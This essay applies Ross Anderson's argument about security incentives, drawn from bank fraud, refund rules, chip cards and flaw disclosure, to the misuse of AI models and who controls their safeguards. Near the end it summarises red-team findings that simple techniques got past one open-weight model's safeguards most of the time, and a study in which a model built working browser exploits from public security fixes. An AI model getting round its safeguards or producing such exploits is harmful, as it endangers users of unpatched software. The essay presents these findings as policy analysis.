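# Ross Anderson's argument about security incentives, applied to the misuse of AI models

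## What did Ross Anderson say about who pays when security fails?

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was a British computer scientist, a professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge and one of the founders of security economics, the study of how money and incentives affect the protection of computer systems. He argued that security tends to fail when the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer the harm if protection fails. His evidence came from bank cards, medical records and office software. The same problem may now arise with the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) models, which means intentionally using a model to cause harm against its developer's intent. The company that sets the safeguards may bear little of the loss.

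In the short conference paper central to this argument, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives". He was responding to a view then common among engineers, that better access controls, cryptography and product-testing tools would solve the problem. He supported his claim about proportions with a series of cases that look odd to an engineer but ordinary to an economist, rather than with a count of failures by cause.

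### The cash machines

Anderson's first example was the disputed cash withdrawal. A customer finds a withdrawal on her statement that she says she never made, but the bank's computer shows that somebody used her card and PIN. Countries differed on whether the burden of proof fell on the customer or the bank.

In the United States, a bank in a dispute with a customer had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible without access to the bank's systems. Anderson wrote that banks there became careless, until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. US banks suffered much less fraud. They spent less on security than the European banks did, but spent the money more effectively.

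The American rule grew out of a lawsuit. In 1980 a New York court believed Dorothy Judd, who denied making several withdrawals, over Citibank, which claimed its machines could not be wrong. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund any disputed electronic transaction unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. British bankers predicted that a similar rule in Britain would lead to a huge number of false claims. But Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) that false claims cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year.

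Anderson learned most of what he knew about the British side from litigation. Hundreds of customers were suing banks and building societies in the High Court in London, and their side hired him as an expert in 1992. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read the victims' statements and searched the technical literature. He published the results in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), and they surprised the people who designed these systems, including him. Thieves hardly ever broke the cryptography. They exploited programming errors, sloppy procedures and the post, and some of them worked for the bank. One clerk in Hastings issued an extra card on a housewife's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank harassed her. The theft was discovered only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed.

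In the Hastings case, the rule on proof contributed to the fraud. Staff who know that complaints will be dismissed have less to fear from stealing, and a bank that keeps no central record of complaints cannot spot a pattern in them. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

The finding about spending rests on a narrower comparison than the 2001 wording suggests. In the 1994 paper, Anderson compared only the use of hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that keep PINs and encryption keys out of the hands of a bank's own programmers. British banks used them, while most US banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, which an engineer would consider weaker. But the modules guard against skilled technical attacks, and the 1994 journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports only two of those among hundreds of documented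 failures. Anderson argued that British banks spent money on this rare threat because they could cite the modules in court when fighting a customer's claim. US banks had to refund the customer anyway, so they could get only the advertised security benefit and generally saw no point in paying for it. In riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles, they used cameras at the machines to settle disputes.

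This still puzzled Anderson years later. He credited the economist Hal Varian, whom he met for dinner in Berkeley in May 2000, with suggesting that the pattern was a classic case of moral hazard.

The comparison of four countries is limited evidence. The 2001 paper gives no fraud rate for any of them, and the United States is the only country on its side of the comparison, so anything else peculiar to American banking or American crime could account for part of the gap. In his own survey, Anderson explained some countries' losses by other factors. Italy had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover. He attributed this to bogus machines and to real ones that worked offline, so that a criminal could copy one card many times and empty the account at several machines at once. He also observed that in many countries losses stayed low simply because organised crime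 had not yet taken an interest.

Bank errors are also hard to measure, and better data would probably strengthen Anderson's argument. A bank that turns complainants away also hides its failures, so official statistics from that period would have made Britain look better than it was. In June 1992 the responsible British minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the banks raised their figure in steps to 1 in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was about 1 in 10,000, some 150 times the minister's figure. Anderson was a paid expert for the plaintiffs, which is a reason to read his British cases as examples of what went wrong and not as a representative sample. Good comparative data remained scarce long afterwards. Anderson's *Bank Fraud Resource Page* describes a later study for the European Commission that urged every member country to publish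 bank fraud figures, as Britain and France already did.

The comparison establishes that a bank can spend more on security and be less secure, and it comes with a documented account of how that happened inside British banks. It cannot show how much of the difference in fraud the liability rule caused.

### Losses that land on someone else

British bank customers had a contract with the bank that failed them, but the victims in Anderson's next case were attacked through strangers' computers. In early 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic until the sites stopped working, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. In a *New York Times* column, *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000), Varian treated this as a failure of incentives. In Anderson's retelling, a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software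 that protects the machine from attack, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

The computer owner in this story would spend the $100 to protect themselves and the $1 to protect Amazon, so the choice doesn't come from laziness or bad information. The harm to Amazon is an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone other than the party who chose it. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), a review Anderson wrote for the journal *Science* with his Cambridge colleague Tyler Moore, compared insecure machines on the Internet to air pollution and traffic congestion. In 2001 Anderson had used the older example of a village common where a hundred peasants graze sheep. A peasant who adds another sheep gets nearly all the benefit, while the other ninety-nine each lose a little grass. Every peasant has the same incentive to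 add sheep, so they overgraze the common until it turns to dust.

Varian's example of the computer owner also shows why a victim's willingness to pay may not help. Amazon would gladly have paid for those machines to be clean, but it had no dealings with their thousands of owners, most of whom did not know their computers were involved.

Medical records are a different case because the buyer gains from weak protection. Hospital directors and insurance companies choose and pay for the systems, and they want account management, cost control and data for research. Patients want privacy but have no part in the purchase. Anderson and Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, noted that such systems gave administrators comprehensive billing features but protected patients' privacy less well. Anderson was blunter in 2001, writing that systems insurers pay for fail to protect privacy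 whenever it conflicts with the insurers' wish to collect information about their clients. More care by insurers would not help, because these systems already do what insurers want.

Anderson gave other examples of the same pattern. Some digital signature laws moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built and relied on the system to the person whose signature was forged. Vendors paid for the official security evaluations of their own products. He called the general practice "risk dumping" and thought it explained more about the design of real systems than any wish to protect users did.

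### Why buyers do not reward security

Anderson argued that the market does not reliably correct this, because customers cannot easily tell how secure software is. If they could, those who suffer when software fails should pay more for software that fails less, and vendors should then find security profitable. He drew on the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not.

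Take a town with 200 used cars for sale. A hundred are good ("plums") and worth $3,000 each. The other hundred are bad ("lemons") and worth $1,000. Each seller knows which kind he has, but a buyer cannot tell. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will value a car at the average:

½ × $3,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $2,000

The owner of a good car worth $3,000 won't sell it for $2,000, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Nobody sells a good car, even though some buyers would have paid $3,000 for one if they could have recognised it.

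Anderson and Moore say software has the same problem. A vendor may describe its product as secure, but buyers have no reason to believe it, and often the vendor does not know either. A firm that spent an extra year on testing would still have to sell at the price of an untested product, so it does not do the testing. The example is starker than most real markets, where reputation and warranties give buyers some information about quality. But security is unusually hard to judge from the outside, because buyers cannot distinguish a product that nobody can break from one that nobody has attacked yet.

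The car market adds to the story of the banks because quality collapses there even though the buyer bears the whole loss from a bad purchase and has every reason to care. Price would normally pass the buyer's loss back to the seller, but it does so only when the buyer can judge the quality of what he is buying.

Anderson also gave an explanation for insecure software that would hold even if buyers had full information. He summed it up with a slogan he attributed to Microsoft: "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought this approach was perfectly rational, though cynics blamed Bill Gates's character. An operating system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, because more users attract more programs. The first copy costs millions to make, and further copies cost almost nothing. Once customers have bought programs and learned the system, switching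 is expensive. These conditions tend to produce one dominant firm and give early entrants a large advantage. A vendor that spent an extra year fixing security flaws might therefore lose the whole market, while leaving the flaws in would cost it little because users bear most of the damage.

Besides reaching the market early, a company trying to build a dominant platform has to win over the people who write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Anderson and Moore added that once a vendor has captured its market, it adds excessive security in forms that lock customers in. On this account, a modest liability for flaws would not have changed much in the early race because the reward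 for arriving first was too large.

### A tendency or a law?

In this report, a party's *exposure* is the share of a loss it must bear itself, and its *control* is its practical ability to add, strengthen or remove a safeguard. In all of Anderson's cases, one party has control and others have much of the exposure.

Anderson wrote that security is prone to fail when the party at risk does not control the investment in it, not that it always fails. In 2001 he wrote that "problems may be expected" when one party protects a system and another suffers if it fails, and in 2006 that such systems are "particularly prone to failure". Anderson (2017) put it more strongly in *The Threat*, an interview for the website Edge, saying that "things break" when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, but he immediately added that real failures are often much more complicated. A 2007 paper with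 Moore, which the blog TaoSecurity quoted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), describes a guard who "does not suffer the full cost of failure". This wording includes guards who bear some of the loss, as most real guards do.

Anderson's evidence supports the weaker reading. If the strong reading were right, British banks would have stayed careless for as long as their customers carried the risk. But in the journal version of his survey, Anderson wrote that an operator in that position has little *short-term* incentive to improve, and that in the longer run, once innocent people face prosecution over disputed withdrawals, the public interest becomes acute. Newspapers, judges and ministers can put pressure on a firm even when it owes its victims nothing.

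A defender can also fail when it both bears the losses and controls the security. In the 2001 paper, Anderson imagined a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug in that time. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year should find about 10,000, which leaves only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.) The defender in this example is an army trying to protect its own informers, so it has a strong motive to succeed, but it would probably still lose.

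The claim is therefore that security is more likely to fail, other things being equal, when the party guarding a system is not the one exposed to the loss. Those other things include the attacker's skill, the state of the technology and any outside pressure on the guard. This claim is harder to refute than the strong one, but less useful for predicting how a particular system will fare.

### Moving the loss or moving the control

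If the problem is that one party bears the loss while another controls the risk, either the loss or the control can be moved. Anderson and Moore leaned towards moving the loss. Legal theorists, they wrote, have long known that liability belongs with the party that can best manage the risk. The American rule on cash machines followed this principle by making the banks, which ran the machines, bear the loss. Varian made a bolder proposal for denial-of-service attacks. He wanted the operators of the networks from which the traffic came to bear the cost, although they had neither launched the attack nor suffered from it. They billed every careless computer owner, so they could press customers to install protective software or include it in the subscription. On this reasoning, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at reasonable cost, even if someone else is more to blame.

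The other way is to leave the loss with the victim but give them some control. Anderson and his colleagues also proposed this, suggesting that bank customers put a trustworthy device of their own between the card and the shop's terminal, so that someone who would have to pay for a fraud could do something to prevent it. This needs no change in the law, but a device in the customer's hand wouldn't stop a clerk in Hastings from printing a second card.

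Formally shifting a loss to another party may not change who pays in practice. By 1994 a new code of banking practice in Britain placed the burden of proof on the banks. Anderson reported that when a customer complained, the banks treated that burden as met once they had stated that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place. Later, when customers moved to online banking, most British banks wrote contracts that made the customer liable for any payment made with the right password, whoever had typed it.

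## Does security improve when the loss is moved to another party?

Britain has recently tested Anderson's remedy on a large scale. Since 7 October 2024, its banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals. Unlike the cash-machine comparison, this change has a known starting date, monthly fraud figures from before and after, and an independent study of the results. The switch to chip cards and the publication of software flaws provide further evidence.

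### The British refund rule

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim makes the payment herself, believing that she is paying a builder, moving her savings to a "safe" account or buying into a fund that does not exist. In unauthorised fraud, a thief uses stolen card or account details. British banks already had to refund unauthorised payments, but had no general duty to refund a payment the customer had asked them to make.

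Many large banks did so anyway under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, reports that members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding one bank that had its own guarantee. The firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. Yet a criminal needs an account to receive the money, often one belonging to a "mule" who passes stolen funds along. The receiving firm decides who may open that account and can monitor it, so it controlled an important safeguard but bore almost none of the losses.

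The new rule changed this by splitting the cost equally. The victim's bank refunds her, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If a victim loses £10,000 and her bank deducts the full excess, she gets £9,900 and the two firms pay £4,950 each. The rule covers transfers between British accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself.

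Firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The consumer group Which? reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The lower limit still covers more than 95% of the value of eligible claims.

### Did fraud fall?

Frontier estimated that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73m a year. Losses per £1m transferred fell from £181 to £116. But UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, shows that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. The table gives its figures, and the second and third columns are calculated from them.

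| Year | APP losses | Losses excluding investment scams | Share of all losses returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | £311m | 42% |
| 2021 | £583m | £412m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485m | £371m | 59% |
| 2023 | £460m | £352m | 62% |
| 2024 | £484m | £326m | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | £355m | 61% |

Most of the disagreement is about dates. Frontier counted a scam in the month when the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims can take a long time to realise that an investment is fake, and one firm that handles their claims told Frontier that its investment cases took 18 months on average to be reported. Many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 total therefore began before the rule took effect. Frontier counted only losses reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams. UK Finance objected that data based on transaction dates alone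 give an incomplete picture.

Excluding investment scams removes the worst of the reporting delay, and the remaining losses were almost the same in 2025 as in 2023. UK Finance also counts business customers and payments abroad, so this does not contradict the fall that Frontier estimates for domestic consumer payments, but that fall is hard to find in the wider total. Losses rose again in the first half of 2026, to £316m, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Delay explains less of this rise, because a victim who reported in that period, 18 months after paying, would have paid in the second half of 2024, shortly before or after the rule started.

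The refund rate also depends on which claims are counted. Frontier found that firms refunded 65% of the value of confirmed scams after the change, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. UK Finance's broader measure shows no improvement on 2023. The gain is clearest among firms that had not joined the voluntary code. The trade publication Payment Expert (2025) reported that 60 firms paid refunds in the first three months, whereas previously only customers of the code's 10 members were likely to get one. But the share refunded in 2025 ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they recorded their cases differently.

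### Did the rule cause the change?

The Payment Systems Regulator attributed the £73m fall to the rule, but Frontier concluded that the rule was a key driver whose effect it could not measure. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Losses had also fallen by 21% between 2021 and 2023, before any firm had to pay. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) puts losses in the first half of 2024 at 18% below those of a year earlier. The earlier trend may have continued, or firms may have been preparing for the rule, whose final terms they had known since December 2023.

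Other changes could also have reduced fraud. More firms began checking that the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, although the largest banks had done this since 2020. From October 2023 the regulator published figures on how each large bank handled fraud. But people also made more payments online and criminals gained better AI tools, so fraud might have grown without the rule.

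The best evidence that the refund rule caused firms to change is that Frontier found more significant action where the rule had created new incentives. Code members had little new reason to stop their own customers from paying criminals, since they already refunded most of those customers. Firms outside the code had a strong new reason to do so, and every firm now had a reason to look for mules among its account holders. One firm outside the code described a review led by its chief executive, followed by new fraud-detection models, a system for holding risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. It called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment". Code members more often said that the rule had sped up work already under way.

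The fraud figures follow a similar pattern. Scam money received, relative to firm size, fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where it had been highest, and by at most 23% at the five where it had been lowest. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad nine months tends to have a more ordinary year afterwards. But together, the figures and the interviews are fairly convincing evidence that the receiving firms could have done more all along and did so once they had to pay.

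Banks had feared moral hazard among customers, who might become careless if somebody else paid for their losses. There is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care, and false claims made up about 0.5% of claims by value, although some firms suspected more than they could prove. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, so its effect on how careful they are has not been fully tested. American banks had also seen few false claims under their cash-machine rule.

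### What the rule cost, and where the fraud went

A refund only moves money from a bank to its customer, so the wider economic case for the rule rests mainly on the scams it prevents. Frontier compared the £73m reduction with the extra £44m to £56m a year that firms spent on prevention and administration, which leaves a gain of £17m to £29m. The benefit rises by £18m if scams that take longer to come to light fell in the same proportion as the rest. The cost rises by £39m if the rule caused all of the recent growth in scam payments abroad. With both adjustments, the result lies between a loss of £4m and a gain of £8m. Frontier still thought the true figure was probably positive, because it assumed that fraud would have grown without the rule.

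Criminals can avoid the rule by choosing a payment route it does not cover, such as a foreign payment. Frontier estimated that consumers' losses on scam payments abroad rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025, after staying fairly stable for several years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59m to £153m, but they were already rising before the rule, and cryptocurrency was growing too. Which? also pointed to another gap in the scheme, transfers between two accounts at the same bank. UK Finance recorded 1,646 such scam payments in 2023 and 17,959 in 2025, though they were worth only £9m.

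### The firms that pay nothing

Most scams start outside the banking system. UK Finance reports that 66% of cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text message. The online cases tend to be small, so they account for 32% of losses, compared with 28% for phone and text cases. British social media companies and phone networks have no duty to refund victims. UK Finance represents the firms that do, so it has an interest in making others share the cost, but its breakdown of scams supports its case.

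In some scams, the victim means to pay a real person or company, and the criminal diverts the money by posing as her bank, her solicitor or her boss. A bank can often catch these scams by checking the name on the account or showing a warning at the right moment. Their share of APP losses fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the person she meant to pay, but the car, romance or investment is fake. The name matches, and she has reason to ignore the warning. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437m.

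A platform that sells an advert for a fake investment is better placed to stop the fraud than the bank that later handles the payment. In a trial with one major platform, sharing the banks' intelligence raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. The British rule put the loss on firms that control only part of the problem. It barely changed the incentives of the platforms, which may even earn money from the fraudulent adverts.

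Britain remains the only country to require refunds for this kind of fraud, Seers reported for Reuters. Other countries have given responsibility to firms that Britain left out. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets duties for banks and phone companies. For example, banks must alert customers to outgoing payments in real time, and phone companies must filter text messages that contain known malicious links. When a customer loses money because a fake message led her to give away her login details, the bank pays the whole loss if it failed in a duty. If the bank met its duties and the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework does not cover payments that the victim authorised herself, and it sets no duties for social media companies.

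Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

The laws in Singapore and Australia can reach more of the firms with control, but they make each claim harder to settle. A British bank does not have to be at fault to owe a refund, and firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Under the Singaporean and Australian laws, someone has to show that a particular firm broke a particular duty, and most of the evidence will be in that firm's records. British cash-machine customers faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s.

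### Chip cards

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard moved losses for a different purpose, to get banks and shops to adopt chip cards together. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on older cards, but a chip is very hard to copy. The chip helps only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it, so neither side gains much by going first. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes the same obstacle for secure Internet protocols, several of which failed to spread because they were of little use until widely adopted.

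The card networks responded by putting the loss from a counterfeit card on whichever side had not upgraded to chips. The shop's side paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop still swiped the stripe, and the bank paid if the shop could read chips but the bank had not issued one. Britain made this change in 2005 and the United States, for most shop purchases, in 2015. Each side could then avoid the loss by upgrading, whatever the other side did.

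UK Finance attributes a steady decline in card counterfeiting since 2008 to the adoption of chip cards, first in Britain and then in the foreign countries where criminals had been using counterfeit British cards. Losses fell from £36.9m in 2016 to £4.7m in 2025. The liability rule sped up adoption, but these figures cannot separate the rule's effect on fraud from the chip's.

Criminals soon found other ways to commit fraud. Moore and Anderson reported that fraud in British shops declined after the change, while fraud at overseas cash machines and in remote purchases "skyrocketed". British cards still carried a magnetic stripe, so a thief could copy one and use it in a country whose machines did not read chips. For a purchase by phone or online, he needed only the card details. The banks had correctly expected losses to fall in shops, but they had underestimated how easy the other kinds of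 fraud were.

Moore and Anderson described a model of this process that Moore developed with the economist Rainer Böhme. A defender faces several threats and is unsure how much each would cost an attacker. In each round, the attacker picks the cheapest one that is still profitable, the defender blocks it, and the attacker moves to the next. An uncertain defender may sensibly protect little at first, wait to see where the attacks come, and then fix those places. In this model, a firm can bear the whole loss and still look careless for a while.

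Remote purchase fraud remains the largest type of British card fraud. Losses were £432m in 2016 and £424m in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. Even so, the displacement was far from complete. Total card fraud fell by about a third relative to spending over that period, and the average loss per remote case fell from £300 to £132.

### Publishing flaws

A rule can also put pressure on a firm without making it pay for the loss. When somebody publishes a software flaw, customers can see that the vendor has not fixed it, and attackers can learn how to use it. Delaying the fix then becomes more embarrassing for the vendor and more dangerous for everyone else.

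In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues compared how quickly vendors released fixes before and after a flaw became public. Their records came from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and from CERT, an American centre that reported flaws to vendors and normally published them after 45 days. Disclosure raised the chance of a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

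This is good evidence that vendors could have worked faster. It does not establish that users were safer overall, since they are exposed between the disclosure and the fix. CERT's delay was a compromise that gave the vendor a deadline before attackers got the information.

British banks responded much less to publicity. Firms told Frontier that they used the regulator's published fraud figures mainly to compare themselves with one another, and Frontier found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. A published flaw is an urgent problem for a vendor because attackers and customers are both watching, but most people have no reason to act on a league table of refund rates until they have been defrauded, when it is too late to choose another bank.

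### When moving the loss works

A party that bears the loss and has some control over the problem may still not act. The payment cases suggest four further conditions for it to do so. These conditions come from a few examples, nearly all about money, so they are better read as reasons these rules had a chance of working than as a general law.

The losses were frequent. British firms closed about 58,400 eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026. A bank that handles many such claims can forecast its costs, try a new warning screen and learn within months whether it works. If the loss came once in twenty years, a manager could underspend on prevention for an entire career without a loss revealing the mistake.

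The losses were also measurable. If £3,000 is stolen, the loss is £3,000, and no court has to value it. Victims' distress has no such clear value, and the rule does not make anyone pay for it. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, complained in 2010 that American banks kept their online fraud losses secret and that firms in general had reason to under-report attacks. Without loss figures, a regulator cannot tell whether a rule has worked. Britain had unusually good figures, but the argument over 2025 shows that they still left much room for dispute.

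A bank transfer is easy to trace because it identifies the receiving account, and therefore the firm that must pay half. It is harder to link a scam to the platform where it began. UK Finance's figures on where scams begin rely on victims' reports, and the origin of 24% of losses in 2025 was unknown. This is a practical reason to make banks pay first, even if a platform could have prevented more of the harm.

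Finally, the firms could afford the refunds. British firms' total refunds barely changed because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. For most firms in Frontier's sample, the refund bill fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one it rose by 2.6%. The £85,000 limit protects firms from the largest claims. Above that limit, members of the old code refunded 37% of the value on average and some firms refunded nothing, so the biggest individual losses can still fall on the victim.

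## Who is harmed by AI misuse, and who can change the safeguards?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as deliberate harm against the developer's intent, and gives the example of a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. The victim of such misuse may never have dealt with the company that could have stopped it. A fraudulent bank transfer, by contrast, leaves a record of who lost the money and which firm received it.

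The Google DeepMind team separated misuse from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm. An AI agent that breaks into a database nobody told it to touch may do great damage, but this is misuse only if a person intended the harm.

The phrase "against the intent of the developer" can be hard to apply. A "nudification" app turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude, and its customers are using it exactly as its maker wants. But if the maker built the app on another company's general image model, and that company forbids such pictures, the maker is misusing the model. It is even harder to classify a developer whose rules forbid something its own product readily does when asked.

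### Who bears the loss?

Misuse can involve four parties. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer, which is sometimes also the developer, builds a product or service on the model. The user gives the model its instructions. A third party is someone who is harmed but has no contract with any of the others.

The table describes four kinds of misuse. Its last column describes terms common in the industry, though the wording varies by company.

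| Harm | Who loses | Who could have prevented it | What terms of service pass to the user or deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | The person who pays, or her bank if it must refund her; also the person whose voice or face the criminal copied | The developer or deployer of the cloning tool; banks, phone companies and online platforms | The user promises to have the speaker's consent; the deployer agrees to police its users |
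| Sexual images made without consent | The person in the picture | The developer or deployer of the image tool; the platform that spreads the picture; app stores and search engines | The user takes responsibility for what he makes |
| Cyberattacks | The organisation under attack, its customers, and people who use the flawed software | The developer of the model; the maker of the flawed software; the organisation itself | The user promises to test only systems whose owners agree; the deployer may have to cover claims against the developer |
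| Help with biological weapons | Potentially anyone, including the developer's own staff | The developer; companies that sell DNA and laboratory supplies | The user promises not to try, but could never pay for the damage |

Terms of service do less than the last column might suggest. They let a developer close an account, and they can settle which of two companies pays if somebody sues. But a criminal who agrees to them does not intend to keep his promise and is often impossible to find. The third party never agreed to the terms, which neither give her a right to sue nor take away any she already has.

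The British refund rule covers some of the cases in the fraud row. If a criminal clones a son's voice to trick his mother into a bank transfer, the rule normally puts the loss on the sending and receiving banks, and the company whose software copied the voice pays nothing. The banks have no contract with that company and will probably never learn which product the criminal used.

Nobody knows how large these losses are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images was well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe it was remained limited. Better counting would only partly help for sexual images, because the harm has no obvious price and no refund can undo it.

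Cyberattacks involve a party that the other rows lack, the company that wrote the vulnerable software. Mozilla, for example, publishes the code for a security fix to its Firefox web browser some time before the update reaches users. During that gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack users who are still waiting for the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an AI model could produce such attacks. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits on its own for six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A user who merely loaded the attacker's web page could have had files and saved passwords stolen.

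The researchers did not attack real users, but their experiments show how little a user can do, since she cannot install an update that does not exist yet. Mozilla could shorten the wait for an update. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse, but it had already published the model for anyone to download.

For biological weapons, the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from tests before release. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. The developer is also at risk because its staff could fall ill, but one company would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a serious epidemic.

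### Control depends on how the developer releases the model

Shah and colleagues write that a developer can limit misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, and protecting the model from theft. Removing a dangerous ability altogether would be better still, but they judged that this had so far proved technically difficult and might damage useful abilities as well. Most of these safeguards work only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

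A hosted model runs on computers operated by or for its developer, and people reach it through a website or an app. The developer can see what users ask for, but it may not recognise misuse, because a careful attacker can split a job into steps that look innocent. When the developer does find a problem, it can suspend an account or add a filter that applies to everyone the same day. Retraining the model takes longer.

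Many developers also sell access to other companies, whose software sends requests to the hosted model. The developer and these companies know different things and control different safeguards. Suppose a security firm uses a model to write fake emails from "the boss" to teach its clients' employees to spot them. A thief would ask for the same emails. The developer sees only the text of the request, while the firm knows who its clients are and whether they agreed to the exercise. The firm can check identities and add its own filters, but only the developer can retrain the model or cut off the firm's access. Each can stop some misuse that the other would miss, but may be tempted to leave the work to the other.

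The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer still decides what to train the model on, whether to teach it to refuse harmful requests, and whether to release it. After release, the developer cannot take back the copies people have downloaded or monitor how they use them. Its licence can forbid misuse, but the developer will rarely know who is breaking the terms.

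Refusals that the developer trained into the weights can also be weak or missing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the safeguarded versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution, but SaferAI's result is consistent with it.

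Some control can remain after a model's weights are published. Many people lack the hardware to run a large model, so they use it through a company that hosts a copy. That company can monitor use and add filters, whether or not the original developer did. But it can't do this for people who run the model on their own machines, and this group grows as smaller models improve. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier, or more recent ones.

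### How long does a closed model's lead last?

If open-weight models can soon do whatever the best closed models can do, the safeguards on closed models only delay misuse. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the open-weight models are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests of ability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

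The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

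The hacking figures are more useful than the general index for assessing misuse, because an attacker needs a model with particular skills, not a high average score. All of these figures exclude the time a developer keeps a model private. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

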